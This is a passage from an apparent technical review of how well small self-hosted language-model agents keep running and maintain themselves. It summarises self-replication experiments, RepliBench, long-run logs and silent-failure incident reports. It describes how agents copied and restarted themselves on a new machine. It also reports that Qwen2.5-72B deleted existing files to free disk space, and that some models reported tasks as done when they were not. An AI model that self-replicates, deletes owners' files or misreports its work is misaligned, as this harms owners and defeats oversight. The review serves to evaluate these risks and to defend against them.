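In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then gave 32 models ten trials each, this time with a second container as the target. Eleven models succeeded at least once. Only eight of the 32 have more than 35 billion parameters, so at least three smaller models must have succeeded, although most of the smaller models failed every trial. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded seven times. The results section reports three successes for Qwen2.5-14B, but the introduction reports a 10% success rate for a model of that size. Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters,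 never succeeded.

With so few trials, these rates are rough. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. All of the models are several generations old, so current small models would probably do better.

The task was easier than a new installation because the researchers supplied the login details for the target machine and the project folder already contained scripts for starting the model server. At each step, the harness also had the model describe the situation, list what was missing and plan three steps ahead. But the researchers made one part harder by leaving some packages out of the project's dependency list. Trials ended after 40 minutes for models with up to 30 billion parameters and after two hours for larger ones.

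Critics argued that the first study showed very little. In the forum thread *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), which has the same title as the paper, Joseph Miller described the method as using a harness "to copy some files and run a script". This is a strong objection to the paper's claims about risk, but the result is still useful for home agents, because copying files and starting the right programs is a large part of how an agent would reinstall itself. However, a trial counted as a success once the copy answered a greeting, and nobody tested whether it was still running the next day.

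The failures are at least as relevant to self-hosting. In one trial of the first study, the agent couldn't start the new model server, suspected that another program was using its port, and stopped its own model server, which ended the attempt. In an extra test of the second study, the target machine had too little disk space, and Qwen2.5-72B deleted existing files. On a home server, those could be the owner's photographs. An agent therefore needs read-only access to the owner's files and an account that can't stop its own model server.

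### RepliBench and lasting deployments

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests the parts of self-replication separately, in 20 groups of tasks. Many concern money, identity checks or security measures, which have little to do with maintaining a computer. The operational tasks involve deploying an agent on new machines and keeping it running.

The institute tested seven frontier models and no small ones. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, which requires only a 7% chance of success per attempt. Among other things, the models still struggled to set up robust, lasting agent deployments from scratch. Some also reported tasks as complete when they had done nothing.

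The AI Security Institute's results from the third quarter of 2025 show the same weakness. The five best models did worst at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. Newer frontier models may have overcome this, but the result still suggests that keeping a deployment running is harder than preparing it. That is a poor sign for small models whose tests end when the server responds.

### Logged runs of small local models

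Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, ran Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The model played five flatmates and the narrator over a simulated year. A full run took 33 to 40 hours, so it tested whether a small model on home hardware could keep working for more than a day.

Luo reports six runs that were meant to cover 52 simulated weeks:

| Run | Weeks completed | Why it ended |
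|---|---|---|
| Full system, first run | 52 | finished |
| Full system, second run | 52 | finished |
| Full system, third run | 50 | the prompt reached the context limit |
| Without memory summaries | 52 | finished |
| Without the health model, first run | 21 | it became too slow after resuming |
| Without the health model, second run | 38 | the Linux system under Windows failed to read or write data |

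Half of the runs stopped early, each for a different reason. The model only wrote the story in these runs, but an agent that maintained its machine would have had to notice and fix these problems. About 10% of the activity records in the three full-system runs also had at least one missing answer. This does little harm in a simulation, but it could lead to a missed backup if the agent were in charge of backups.

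*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) tested small models in a job closer to a standing agent's, though the models controlled simulated household devices rather than the computer they ran on. They worked through Home Assistant, a home automation program, and had to prepare the house for a power cut. Qwen3.8-27B was among the best open models. Gpt-oss-20b ignored a warning of a four-hour power cut and reported that nothing needed fixing. Nearly every time, Gemma 4 26B A4B called a tool that didn't exist.

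### Eight weeks of silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) contains the most detailed log of a deployed agent. The agent is Wu's personal assistant, which runs on a Mac and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting news and writing summaries. Its main model is a self-hosted Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, nearly seven times the size of the largest small models. Wu maintains the system with help from Claude, so the log shows what breaks in such a system but provides little evidence of how well its own model could repair it.

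Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic check still passed. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and people discovered about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output.

In the 13-hour case, the agent had written a note about a finished task into one of its harness's control files. The harness then prompted the model to answer every message with a fixed code word, which the harness removed before sending the reply. The user therefore received nothing, even though every program worked as designed.

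The 60-day failure affected backups to an external drive, because the Mac's privacy settings blocked scheduled jobs from using it. The settings also blocked some of the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. A small model that stops at the first plausible cause would probably have missed it.

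A model can also mistake error messages for data. A fault in one nightly job saved error messages where the next step expected notes, and the model turned them into a report about a crisis at the company Hugging Face. An agent that writes its own status reports could make the same mistake and leave its owner unaware that a service is broken.

### What the logs and anecdotes leave out

Wu's log includes only silent failures with a completed analysis. It omits crashes that triggered an alarm and any failures that nobody has noticed yet, so it can't be used to calculate an overall failure rate. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, without an independent check.

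*Octopus Protocol* (2026), which describes an agent that controls robot hardware, lists every repair episode in its deployments, including 19 in one run of 2 hours and 36 minutes. The full list avoids reporting only the successes. But nobody planted faults, so we can't tell from it how many the agent missed.

Anecdotes are even less reliable, because people are more likely to write about an agent that did something impressive or disastrous than about one that ran uneventfully or that they soon gave up on. Few accounts include how long the agent ran or how often someone had to intervene. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), for example, mentions agents that lost track of their work over long sessions and crashes that required a manual restart, but gives no counts.

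Reports about "local agents" may not involve a local model. OpenClaw, the agent program that Wu used, runs on its owner's computer with full access to the system, but according to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), it uses a frontier model such as Claude or Gemini. A report of success with OpenClaw is therefore evidence about small models only if it names the model.

### From minutes to months

The table compares how long different tests and deployments lasted.

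| Test or report | Time covered | Small model acts | Work on the agent's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.8-27B at Vals AI | about 15 minutes per task | yes | none |
| Incident-Arena | up to 1 hour | no | none |
| Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) | up to 40 minutes or 2 hours | in most trials | sets up a copy |
| Zhong and colleagues | 8 hours to build, 30 minutes of final testing | no | none |
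| Luo | 33–40 hours per full run | yes | none |
| Wu | 55 days | no | the owner and Claude maintain it |

A month has 720 hours, or nearly 2,900 times the length of the average Terminal-Bench attempt in the first row. Even a flawless run of a day or two would say little about a month. If stoppages occur at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. After 40 hours without a stoppage, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

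$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{40}\approx 0.075,$$

or one stoppage every 13 hours. To show that an agent stops less than once a month, it would have to run for about 90 days without stopping.

The rate is unlikely to be constant, because some faults need time to develop. If logs grow by 1 GB a day and the disk has 50 GB free, the disk fills after 50 days. During an eight-hour test, the logs would grow by only a third of a gigabyte, too little to reveal the problem.

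Simulated time makes some of this faster to test. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents weeks-long tasks, such as watching the news or sending a daily summary, and moved the clock forward whenever an agent waited. Agents that chose how long to sleep sometimes skipped whole days. Scheduled jobs worked better on the two tasks that required a web browser. With them, even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models, delivered every daily summary correctly. A small agent is therefore probably more reliable if the operating system's scheduler wakes it at fixed times.

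The simulated clock stops while the model generates text, so slow generation uses no simulated time. The agents also monitor news and markets, and the simulation doesn't include disks filling up or model servers crashing while the agents are idle.
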